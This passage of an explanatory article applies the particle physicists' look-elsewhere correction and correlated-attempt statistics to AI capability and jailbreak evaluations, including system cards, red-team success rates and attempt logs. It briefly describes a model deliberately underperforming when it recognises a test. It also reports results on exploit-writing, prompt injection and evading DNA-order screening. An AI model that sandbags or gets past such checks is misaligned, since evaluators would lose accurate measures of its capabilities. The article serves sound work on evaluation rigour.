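The chance of a false exclusion is therefore never more than α, and this remains true if physicists test thousands of masses. What matters is the number of null hypotheses that can be true at the same time. If that number is k, then:

chance of any false exclusion ≤ k × α

For a single particle, which can have only one mass, k is 1 and no correction is needed. Some theories predict five Higgs particles, so k would be 5. Lockhart shows that physicists could then keep the overall error rate at the 2σ level, or 2.275%, by requiring about 2.6σ at each mass. This threshold would still not depend on the number of masses they scan.

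### A capability is absent

Part of Lockhart's argument carries over to claims that a model lacks a capability. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on one task and wants to conclude that none of them gives a success rate of 1% or more. For each prompt, the evaluator needs enough failed attempts to rule out such a rate with at most a 5% chance of error. If one prompt has a success rate of 1% or more, the evaluator can reach the false conclusion only by wrongly ruling out that prompt. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many other prompts there are.

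However, a safety report may clear a model of a whole list of dangerous capabilities. Unlike a particle, which has only one mass, a model can have 50 dangerous capabilities at once, so k is 50. Suppose it does have all 50, and the evaluator has a 5% chance of missing each one. If the tests are independent, the evaluator will wrongly clear the model of at least one capability about 92% of the time.

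A Bonferroni correction would reduce the allowed error for each capability from 5% to 0.1%. To rule out a success rate of 1%, the evaluator would then need 688 consecutive failures per capability instead of 299. The physicists' exemption therefore applies to many tries at one capability, but not to a long list of capabilities.

No number of failures can rule out every success rate. Lockhart notes that physicists can test whether a Higgs boson exists at the production rate that theory predicts, but not whether it exists at any rate at all. Similarly, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 520 failures out of 520 independent attempts show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.57%. But a model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 520 straight failures about 95% of the time.

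The number of attempts needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. The same paper gives the example of a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator starts out thinking that the model is equally likely to have a given rate of harmful responses or half that rate. The odds would favour the lower rate strongly enough to justify release after 915 harmless responses if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

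These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers will do. An evaluator could run one weak prompt 92,097 times and learn only that this prompt doesn't work. The main danger in claiming that no attack works is that the evaluator tried too few different attacks, or none that could have succeeded.

Improving the attempts can provide more evidence than adding more of them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign with a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless responses to provide as much evidence, if the unsafe model had a harm rate of 0.1% and the acceptable one 0.05%.

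Physicists worry about weak tests too. Lockhart wrote the note after a meeting in Banff where participants discussed whether it is wrong to rule out a mass at which the experiment could not have detected the particle. Physicists can predict from theory how strong the signal should be, but evaluators have no comparable theory, so they need to run the same search on a control model known to have the capability.

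Lockhart also considers what happens if physicists look for a discovery first and exclude masses only if they don't find one. False exclusions remain rare overall. But if a particle is expected to produce a signal of 7σ or more and physicists miss it, they will almost certainly go on to exclude the particle. Similarly, an evaluator whose elicitation fails badly will see only failures, which look like strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

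### Trial factors in AI evaluations so far

No published evaluation of dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks appears to have applied a trial factor, although tools for simple corrections exist. For example, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package for AI evaluations and compares the Bonferroni correction with several alternatives on simulated data.

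Yang and Chen's work on leaderboards comes closest to a look-elsewhere correction. They calculate that 27 related variants require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are. At the 5% level, this is a trial factor of about 5 to 19, and it raises the lead needed for significance from 1.64σ to between 2.3σ and 2.8σ.

For dangerous capabilities, the look-elsewhere correction is an analogy that nobody has properly tested. A mass range contains a limited number of separate masses, but there is no obvious limit to the prompts an evaluator might write. Evaluators also seldom have a model that lacks the capability but is otherwise similar, which would be the equivalent of simulated background. One way to test the analogy would be to build such models and run the full search on each. If the correction works, no more than about 5% of them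 should produce a corrected p-value below 5%.

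## Counting the attempts behind a reported result

Any correction for a best-of-many result needs a count of attempts, which evaluation reports seldom give in one place. Readers can often reconstruct the count by identifying each stage at which the evaluator could have tried again.

### The layers of a search

Suppose an evaluator tests every combination of three model versions, five prompts, two sets of tools and three effort settings, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 90 configurations. Generating ten programs per task with each configuration gives 900 programs per task.

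Many evaluators instead start from a standard configuration and change one thing at a time. They would need only ten configurations: the standard one, two with other model versions, four with other prompts, one with the other tools and two with other effort settings. That makes 100 programs per task. To work out the count, readers therefore need to know which combinations the evaluator ran as well as the list of options.

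How each layer affects the count depends on how the evaluator uses the results. Ten programs give ten chances of success if only one has to pass, but if the evaluator averages their results, they produce one score, and the repetition only makes it more precise.

| Layer | Adds chances if | Only repeats if |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per prompt | one success is enough | the evaluator averages them |
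| Prompts, tools and scaffolds, sampling settings | the evaluator reports the best | the evaluator averages over all of them |
| Fine-tuned versions and checkpoints | the highest score counts | the evaluator averages over all of them |
| Judges | a pass from any judge is enough | the evaluator averages their scores |
| Human testers | one tester's success is enough | the evaluator gives a rate across all testers |
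| Abandoned pilot runs | the evaluator would have reported a success | they only repeat runs that a fault cut short |

A scaffold is software that lets a model work in steps, for example by passing it the output of its tools. A fine-tuned version of a model has had extra training for a particular purpose, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

Adding judges can give a wrong answer more chances to pass, even though the model gets no more attempts at the task. If two judges each wrongly accept 1% of incorrect programs, independently of each other, accepting any program that either judge passes doubles the error rate to about 2%. Requiring both judges to pass it cuts the rate to 0.01%.

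Attempts by human testers should be counted for each person and then summed, because some testers make far more attempts than others. Reports often give hours worked instead, and readers can't convert those into attempts without knowing how many conversations a tester holds per hour.

Multiplying the layers gives the raw number of chances, which can still be higher or lower than the effective number.

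### Stopping at the first success

Evaluators often stop testing a model on a task once it succeeds. Suppose an evaluator allows up to 90 programs but stops when the 12th passes the hidden tests. If those tests pass 1% of wrong programs, a model that cannot do the task would get a pass within 12 attempts about 11% of the time, which is the p-value for a pass this early. The p-value would be about 60% if the reader knew only that one of the 90 permitted attempts had passed.

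The success rate is harder to estimate. One success in 12 attempts suggests a rate of 8.3%, but an evaluator who always stops at the first success will often stop early by luck. If the true rate is 1% and there is no limit on attempts, dividing one by the number of attempts gives 4.7% on average.

Stopping early also means that hard tasks get more attempts than easy ones. Suppose a model always solves ten of 20 tasks and never solves the other ten, and the limit is ten attempts per task. The evaluator makes one attempt at each easy task and ten at each hard one, for a total of 110. Ten successes in 110 attempts is 9%, although the model would solve 50% of the tasks with one attempt each. Readers can avoid confusing these two rates if they know the stopping rule and the number of attempts on each task.

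Checking a result repeatedly as data come in creates a similar problem, which physicists sometimes call the "look-elsewhen" effect. Grosso and colleagues consider it small at the 5σ threshold, partly because physicists analyse their data in a few large batches, but note that it can matter at lower thresholds, and evaluators often use much lower ones. An evaluator who checks the score after every batch and stops once it looks impressive should therefore report the number of checks.

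### Where the count ends

Counting can go on almost indefinitely, since a developer runs many evaluations on each model and tests many models. Physicists have the same difficulty. Grosso and colleagues describe three possible scopes for "elsewhere", each of which has a rough equivalent in AI evaluation:

| Scope in physics | Equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| One distribution, such as a histogram of masses | One evaluation, with every configuration tried on it |
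| Several analyses, such as related searches at one experiment | All the evaluations of one model |
| All the analyses at a laboratory | A developer's whole testing programme |

The choice of which attempts to count can change the conclusion. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on one set of tasks, and the best has a local p-value of 0.001. If all the tests are independent, the chance of at least one result this strong in the evaluation is about 2%. If the developer runs 12 such evaluations on the model, the chance is 21%. If it tests five models this way in a year, the chance is 70%. Grosso and colleagues similarly note that a 3σ excess may excite the graduate student who found it but not the head of the experiment, who is responsible for hundreds of other searches.

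Even within one distribution, physicists have to decide where the search range ends. Before the discovery of the Higgs boson, an earlier collider had ruled out masses below 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence. Leaving those masses out would have made the correction smaller. Grosso and colleagues favour including them, because most physicists would still have claimed a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. Evaluators can apply the same test and count a prompt they expected to fail, or a run they abandoned, if they would have reported a success from it.

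When a search covers many distributions, physicists can make the correction in two steps. The CMS experiment's general search for new physics first corrects the most significant excess in each distribution for the places searched within it. It then uses simulations to estimate how often any of the distributions would produce a corrected p-value that small. In the example with 20 prompts, correcting within one evaluation gives 2%, and then correcting across 12 evaluations raises it to 21%.

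If theory fixes how strong the signal should be in each analysis, physicists can combine the analyses into a single test and need no correction across them. A developer can do something similar by deciding in advance how to combine 12 evaluations into one overall score.

Particle physicists by convention correct only for the range searched in the published analysis. They rely on the 5σ threshold, rather than a formal correction, to allow for everything else a laboratory does. AI evaluators who use a threshold of p = 0.05 don't have that margin, so they have more reason to count attempts outside the published analysis.

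The range of attempts counted should match the claim. Someone who says a model did well on one set of tasks needs to count only the attempts in that evaluation. A developer that says a model has crossed a danger threshold should count every test that could have led to the same announcement. A journalist who picks the most alarming result from a year of evaluation reports should count the attempts in all of those reports, even if each evaluator's own search was narrow.

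Grosso and colleagues insist that physicists state whatever scope they choose, and they regard a global p-value as incomplete without it. The same rule would suit evaluation reports. A report could describe a result as "the best of 20 prompts in this evaluation, which is one of 12 we ran on this model", which gives readers enough information to apply a wider correction themselves.

### What two developers disclose

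Developers usually publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later. The table compares one capability test and one safeguard test from each developer. For OpenAI's capability test, it uses the SRE-Bench results given earlier.

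| Test | Number of attempts | How the developer combines them | Spread | Missing from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ExploitBench (capability) | 410 runs: 41 bugs, 5 trials, 2 modes | Averages, and a total of full successes | None in the text | Number of bugs exploited at least once |
| Anthropic: classifier coverage (safeguard) | A set of harmful examples | Share of examples flagged | None in the text | Number of examples |
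| OpenAI: SRE-Bench (capability) | One and four per task | Share solved within each number | Gap between the two rates | Results for individual tasks |
| OpenAI: multi-turn jailbreaks (safeguard) | A budget of n attempts | The model must resist all n | Change as n grows | Length of an attempt |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Anthropic reports ten runs on each of 41 bugs, or 410 runs in total, of which 222 (54%) ended in a full exploit. The share of bugs that the model exploited at least once is less certain. With ten runs per bug, the 222 exploits must cover at least 23 bugs and could cover all 41, so the share could be anything from 56% to 100%.

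In half of the runs, the model worked without interruption. In the other half, the test software sent it a reminder to continue if it stopped early, which raised its average progress from 11.80 of 16 steps to 12.61. A run with several reminders is arguably several attempts, but Anthropic does not report how many reminders the model received.

The number of attempts matters much less when nearly all of them succeed. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 runs, with five runs starting from each of 50 groups of crashes. With only five failures, at most one group could have failed in every run, so the model succeeded at least once from 49 or more groups. However, it could look through all the crashes and choose one to develop, so many of the 245 exploits may use the same few bugs.

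Another test uses about 830 starting points in open-source software. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 "targets", while two other Claude models got it in 13 and 4 "trials". The text does not give the number of trials per target. The figures are directly comparable if each target had one trial, but if there were several, 17 targets could represent more than 17 successful trials.

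Model versions are harder to count. Anthropic ran its chemical and biological evaluations on several snapshots of Mythos 5.1. Some tended to refuse the tasks, so it took several scores from an earlier snapshot without safeguards against harmful requests. On one virology test the reported score was 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The text does not say which snapshot produced that score or how Anthropic would choose between snapshots with different scores. If 0.81 was the highest of several scores, luck could easily explain the margin. This matters little here, because Anthropic already treats the model as having the capability in question.

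Another task in the same group of tests was to design DNA fragments for ten viruses that would get past DNA suppliers' checks. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria only once, for one virus, and the text doesn't give the number of trials. Anthropic also doubts that the automatic grading reliably identifies designs that would work, so both the number of trials and the grader's error rate matter here.

Anthropic measured how many harmful cybersecurity examples were flagged by its classifiers, which are separate systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It reports that they "fully saturate this evaluation", which suggests that they caught all or nearly all of the examples. A perfect score on 50 independent examples would rule out a miss rate above 5.8% with 95% confidence, while one on 5,000 would rule out anything above 0.06%. The result would also be weaker evidence if the examples overlapped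 with the classifiers' training data, which the description leaves open.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with automated attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. One minus the model's success rate is the attacker's chance of succeeding within n attempts, so the measure already accounts for the number of attempts. The description omits how many turns an attempt can last and whether all n attempts come from the same attacker.

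Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI averages over individual queries instead. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. If failures were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI also used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and reported 95% confidence intervals for the results. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI acknowledges that those models' low scores are expected. Some of Astra's lead over them may come from this choice of prompts, and the confidence intervals do not account for that. To test whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

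Outside testers sometimes make the number of attempts clearer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, labels its results for chemical and biological safeguards as the chance of a break "within one attempt", and gives 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the chemical test. The AI Security Institute often reports successes out of ten. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. The institute's chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows the best attempts as separate dashed lines, so readers can distinguish them from typical ones. Ten attempts still leave a lot of uncertainty, since two successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

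### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed published standard for such reports. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to develop it. A report can earn full, partial or no credit on each criterion. Information that an AI developer publishes elsewhere does not count, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one document.

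Several criteria bear on the number of attempts:

- **Elicitation.** For partial credit, the report must describe the prompts, tools, scaffolds and sampling strategy, including any use of best-of-N, which means generating N responses and keeping the best. Full credit also requires details such as how the developer designed the prompts, the sampling settings, and the limits on time or computing.
- **Model versions.** The report must identify the versions tested and state whether any was identical to the released model.
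- **Scores.** The report must give suitable summary figures, which McCaslin and colleagues expect will usually be the mean and the maximum. It must also give a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs.
- **Other test conditions.** The report must give results with different safeguards or tools, or state that the developer did not run such tests.

A developer that met all of these would disclose most of the layers. But the criteria for elicitation and performance do not require the developer to state how many prompts or configurations it tried and discarded. They also exempt best-of-N results from stating the number of runs separately, on the grounds that N already gives it. Yet a reported score could use the best of five responses to each question and also be the highest from 20 complete runs, in which case N would give only the five.

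The example answers from McCaslin and colleagues show how easily the number of attempts can become unclear. In one, a hypothetical developer generates five responses to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. It then generates up to three more for questions with low scores, using different prompts, so hard questions get up to eight attempts and easy ones only five. The developer also uses the scores to choose the best response, which a user without the correct answers could not do.

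In another example, adding a scaffold raises the average score from 47.3% to 52.6%. Allowing more computing and taking the best of five responses raises it further, to 63.7%. Because the developer made these last two changes together, readers can't tell how much of the 11.1-point gain came from taking the best of five.

### What the law requires

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), developers that sign the code must send the EU AI Office a framework for managing severe risks that meets the code's criteria. California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish such a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The paper's summary of the two sets of rules mentions no duty to publish the number of attempts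 behind a reported result.

The frameworks are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. A developer could make a specific commitment by promising in its framework to publish a log of attempts. In California, breaking that promise might lead to a fine, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. METR (2025) has released a safety framework that anyone can reuse, and such a promise would fit in its sections on evaluation standards and model reports.

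### A one-page attempt log

A log for the programming evaluation might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model solves 58% of the tasks with the best configuration |
| Scope | All runs of this model on these tasks; 11 other evaluations have their own logs |
| Tasks | 100 final tasks and 30 separate practice tasks |
| Model versions | 2: the released model and one earlier checkpoint |
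| Configurations | 20: every combination of 2 versions, 5 prompts and 2 sets of tools |
| Samples | 3 programs per task with each configuration |
| Final attempts | 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 |
| Practice attempts | 8 prompts × 30 tasks = 240; the best 5 prompts went forward |
| Abandoned attempts | 300, because of a server fault; nobody saw the scores |
| Human testers | None |
| Stopping rule | Complete all planned runs |
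| Judge | Hidden tests, which passed 2 of 200 programs known to be wrong |
| Selection rule | Highest average score among the 20 configurations |
| Results | Highest 58%, median 51%, lowest 46% |
| Withheld | Wording of the prompts; an outside institute has the full records |

The developer made 6,540 attempts, but the 58% is the best of only 20 scores. For a claim that the model had solved one particularly hard task, the relevant count would be 60, because each of the 20 configurations produced three programs for that task. Readers can work out both counts from the same page. For a test with human attackers, the log should also give the number of testers, their hours and the number of conversations.

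Keeping such a log should take little of a safety team's time, because the software that runs an evaluation can record most of the entries automatically and no extra attempts are needed. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their much longer standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Informal tests are harder to record, because a researcher may try dozens of prompts by hand before the evaluation begins. Even a rough figure, such as "about 50 prompts over two days", would be much better than no figure.

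Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some entries than others. Developers may not want competitors to see their prompts, scaffolds or training methods. The number of prompts reveals little about their wording, but the number of checkpoints might reveal something about how a developer trains its models. In that case, the developer could publish a range.

The risk of misuse is most serious for safeguard tests. Attackers would learn where to concentrate from a log in which one type of attack succeeds once in 200 attempts and the others never succeed. They would learn much less from the total number of attempts and the overall success rate, and Gray Swan already publishes overall rates for 54 models. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they share them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from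 that body. A developer could likewise publish the totals and give the institute the breakdown by type of attack.

A log can also be incomplete. A developer that wanted a better-looking result could label unsuccessful configurations as practice runs or leave them out. An outside body could check for this if it had access to the original run records, which usually include dates and settings.

Developers may also worry that reporting a high count will make them look as if they were fishing for a result. But a high count of varied attempts strengthens a claim that a model lacks a capability. When the claim is that the model has a capability, readers need the count so they can discount the result accordingly or ask for a fresh test.

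## Estimating the effective number when attempts are correlated

To convert the raw number of attempts in a log into an effective number, evaluators need to know how strongly the attempts tended to succeed or fail together. Physicists face the same question when they search many histograms. Chekanov and Weik (2026), in *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data*, note that positive correlation between histograms can make the effective number of trials smaller than the raw count. Evaluators can often estimate the correlation between attempts from repeated attempts at the same tasks, although they can't count upcrossings of a smooth curve.

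### Why attempts succeed or fail together

Attempts are most often correlated because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks in a set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If we know how hard a task is, fresh attempts at it can be fully independent. But if we pick a task at random without knowing its difficulty and the first attempt succeeds, the task is probably one of the easy ones, so the chance that a second attempt succeeds rises from 50% to 82%.

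Whether correlation between attempts matters depends on the claim. If the claim is about one particular task, 90 independent samples count as 90 attempts, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N holds with p as the success probability on that task. But 90 attempts at one task provide far less evidence about how well the model does on tasks of that kind than one attempt at each of 90 tasks.

Similar prompts also make attempts more correlated. If ten paraphrases all leave out the file format that the hidden tests require, the resulting programs will mostly fail together.

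Sampling settings can have an even stronger effect. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so 100 runs may produce 100 copies of the same program. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *UpSkill* that repeated attempts with the same prompt and settings can be strongly correlated when sampling is close to deterministic. They add that training a model to succeed on its first attempt can narrow the range of its responses.

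A shared judge is another source of correlation. If the hidden tests miss a bug, they will pass every program that contains it, so false passes come in clusters. Asking the same judge again helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models each rated the same items ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ones. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

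The model's own behaviour may also make attempts correlated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that recognises a test and follows a single strategy throughout, such as deliberately underperforming. All the attempts together can then reveal no more about the model's abilities than that one strategy does.

### The variance formula

Survey researchers solved a version of this problem decades ago. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing four of them provides less information than interviewing one person in each of four households. Repeated attempts at one task are correlated in a similar way.

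The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the outcomes of two attempts at the same task are correlated. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if the attempts at each task either all succeed or all fail. When the only link between attempts is the difficulty of the task, ρ is the variance of the tasks' success rates divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average success rate. In the example with easy and hard tasks, ρ is 0.16 ÷ 0.25, or 0.64.

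To derive the effective number, score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. A single attempt has variance s(1 − s). The variance of the total from k attempts is the sum of their k variances plus a covariance of ρs(1 − s) for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs:

variance of the number of successes = k × s(1 − s) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Dividing by k² gives the variance of the observed success rate. With m independent attempts, that variance would be s(1 − s)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

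effective number of attempts = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the bracket the design effect. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and can never exceed it:

| Attempts at one task | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 |

Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the correlation ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They calculate that with ρ = 0.1, the tenth attempt adds about a quarter of an independent attempt, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth of one. The formula also works when some pairs of attempts are more correlated than others, as long as ρ is the average over all pairs.

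Because of the ceiling, extra tasks usually improve an estimate of average performance more than extra attempts do. If ρ is 0.5 and an evaluator can run 1,000 attempts in total, 100 attempts at each of ten tasks are equivalent to about 20 independent attempts, while two attempts at each of 500 tasks are equivalent to about 667.

### Estimating ρ from a log

An evaluator can estimate ρ from any log that records the number of attempts and successes for each task. The usual method compares how much success rates differ between tasks with how much outcomes vary within each task. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of five tasks and succeeds 0, 0, 2, 5 and 8 times, for an overall rate of 30%.

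1. **Between tasks.** Subtract 0.3 from each task's success rate, square the results and add them up, which gives 0.48. Multiply by the ten attempts per task and divide by the number of tasks minus one: 4.8 ÷ 4 = 1.2.
2. **Within tasks.** Multiply each task's number of successes by its failure rate and add up the results, which gives 5.7. Divide by the number of attempts minus the number of tasks: 5.7 ÷ 45 = 0.127.
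3. **Combine.** Divide the difference between the two figures by the first plus nine times the second, where nine is the number of attempts per task minus one: (1.2 − 0.127) ÷ (1.2 + 9 × 0.127) = 0.46.

With ρ = 0.46, each set of ten attempts is equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and all 50 are equivalent to about 10. If tasks have different numbers of attempts, an average replaces the ten.

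Five tasks are too few for a reliable estimate of ρ. Bay and Yearick measured the uncertainty in their own estimates by resampling the tasks with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating ρ each time. For one model on a set of school maths problems, the estimate was 0.41, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.54.

They also caution that the method can return a small or negative value when the model solves nearly every task every time, or almost never solves any. They advise replacing a negative value with zero. This unreliability at the extremes is a serious limitation in tests of dangerous capabilities, where successes may be very rare. If a model makes 90 attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeds once in all 900, the calculation gives exactly zero. But a single success can't show whether successes cluster, so the zero isn't evidence that the attempts were independent.

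Bay and Yearick applied the method to published logs in which two Llama 3 models attempted each of many maths problems up to 10,000 times. The attempts at any given problem were independent, so ρ, which was between 0.41 and 0.61, measured only how much the problems differed in difficulty. With ρ in that range, 10,000 attempts at one problem were about as informative as two independent attempts for estimating average accuracy.

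They used a second log to look for correlation beyond task difficulty. In each of five separate sessions, a small Llama model had made 256 attempts at each of 500 maths problems. If something about a session had made its attempts unusually good or bad, a problem's success rate would have shifted between sessions by more than chance would explain. The rates hardly did so. The correlation within a problem was about 0.0007, compared with 0.40 for the log as a whole, so practically all of the correlation came from task difficulty.

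*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures ρ on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, and FRAMES, which tests whether models can find facts across several documents. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models name individuals in their answers, measures it on 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

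| Log | ρ | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.41 to 0.47 | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 0.48 to 0.61 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Agent tasks (GAIA) | 0.30 to 0.77 | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| Finding facts in documents (FRAMES) | 0.50 to 0.71 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Naming individuals | 0.26 | 3.9 |

None of these logs comes from a test of dangerous capabilities, so evaluators who run such tests should estimate ρ from their own data where they can. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* treats a high ρ as a good sign, because it means an agent performs consistently on each task and most of the variation comes from differences between tasks.

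Correlation can make a comparison more precise. If two models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference between them. *Who Gets Named* therefore warns that applying the usual design effect to comparisons between models would correct in the wrong direction.

### Checking for copies

A ρ close to 1 can mean that a model always solves some tasks and never solves others, or that the evaluator recorded the same attempt many times. A log of successes and failures looks the same in both cases, but the evaluator can distinguish them by reading the responses.

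Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that the hundred attempts in one arm of their experiment were copies of a single attempt. To detect this, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each task by the number of attempts, then taking the median across tasks. With a hundred attempts, the ratio ranges from 0.01 when all the responses are identical to 1 when they are all different. In their main results, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00.

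They advise treating a low figure as a warning rather than an error. A safety filter may return the same stock refusal every time it blocks a request, and those identical responses are a sign that it is working. Short answers also repeat even when attempts are independent. On a four-option question, 100 independent attempts can produce at most four distinct answers.

A high figure doesn't prove that the attempts are independent, because two programs can use different variable names and still contain the same mistake. In the log with 256 attempts per problem, the model typically gave the equivalent of only about 13 different final answers. Evaluators can apply the check twice, once to the full text and once to whatever the judge scores, such as the final answer or the list of tests passed.

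### Different effective numbers for different claims

The variance formula gives the number of independent attempts that would estimate an average success rate as well as the correlated attempts do, not the number that would have the same chance of producing at least one success. Shah and colleagues call the formula a crude heuristic for estimating the second number, and an example shows how far off it can be.

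Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts on average, ρ is 0.1, and an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task. The variance formula gives 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9 effective attempts.

To find the chance of at least one success, we need to know how success rates vary between tasks. The beta-binomial model is a common choice. It assumes that each task's success rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that attempts at the task are then independent. Two numbers set the shape of the curve:

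α = s(1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.09

β = (1 − s)(1 − ρ)/ρ = 8.91

With these values, about 68% of tasks have a success rate below 0.1%, and about 3% have one above 10%. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is a product of 100 factors:

(8.91 ÷ 9) × (9.91 ÷ 10) × … × (107.91 ÷ 108) = 0.795

The factors rise because each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard. The first attempt fails with probability 99%, but after 99 failures the hundredth fails with probability 99.92%. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is therefore about 20.5%, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. About 23 independent attempts would give the same chance.

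The 100 attempts are therefore equivalent to 9 independent attempts for calculating the variance, and 23 for calculating the chance of at least one success. Using 9 for the second calculation would give 8.8%, less than half the correct figure. The two numbers differ because a few easy tasks produce many successes each. These repeated successes greatly increase the variance, but a task with 40 successes counts the same as a task with one when calculating the chance of at least one success.

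The two numbers also behave differently as attempts increase. With 1,000 attempts, the variance formula gives 9.9, close to its ceiling of 1/ρ = 10, while matching the chance of at least one success gives 43. The earlier estimate that four attempts on SRE-Bench were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones also came from matching success rates, so that ceiling doesn't apply to it.

A claim that a model never succeeds needs an effective number of attempts that matches the probability of no successes. In the earlier example, 520 failures in 520 independent attempts ruled out a success rate above 0.57% with 95% confidence. Suppose the 520 prompts are instead 52 families of ten paraphrases, with ρ = 0.5 within each family. The variance formula gives about 95 effective attempts, which would rule out only rates above 3.1%. The beta-binomial model gives a limit of 2.0%. If paraphrases always succeeded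 or failed together, there would be 52 effective attempts and the limit would be 5.6%. An evaluator who isn't sure how success rates vary should report the range of limits.

The look-elsewhere correction needs another number again, because it concerns the chance that the best of several results is a false alarm. Geneticists, who often test many related variants, define it by turning the Šidák correction around:

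effective number of tests = ln(1 − global p-value) ÷ ln(1 − local p-value)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small p-values the result is almost the same as the trial factor.

Correlation lowers this number, as the example of 20 equally good prompts shows. If their scores are independent, the best reaches 60 out of 100 about 44% of the time. But all the prompts are tested on the same 100 tasks, and an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance falls to about 23%, the same as for about nine independent prompts. The variance formula would give 1.9, so an evaluator who used it would discount the result far too little.

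The gap widens in large searches. In *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled*, Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016) consider 1,000 tests in which every pair of results has a correlation of 0.4. They calculate that keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% requires a p-value threshold of about 0.011% for each test. That threshold corresponds to 484 independent tests, whereas the variance formula would give 2.5.

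| Claim | What the effective number should match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's average success rate is 1% | The variance of the estimated rate | 100 attempts count as 9 |
| At least one attempt will succeed, or none will | The chance of at least one success | 100 attempts count as 23 |
| The best prompt's score is too high to be luck | The chance of a false alarm at that score | 20 prompts count as 9 |

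The false-alarm calculation must use the correlation that holds under the null hypothesis. Real successes may cluster strongly because tasks differ in difficulty, but when a lone pass might be the judge's mistake, the evaluator needs to measure how strongly the judge's mistakes cluster. An evaluator can estimate this by giving the judge many programs known to be wrong, from many different tasks.

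### Counting tests from a correlation matrix

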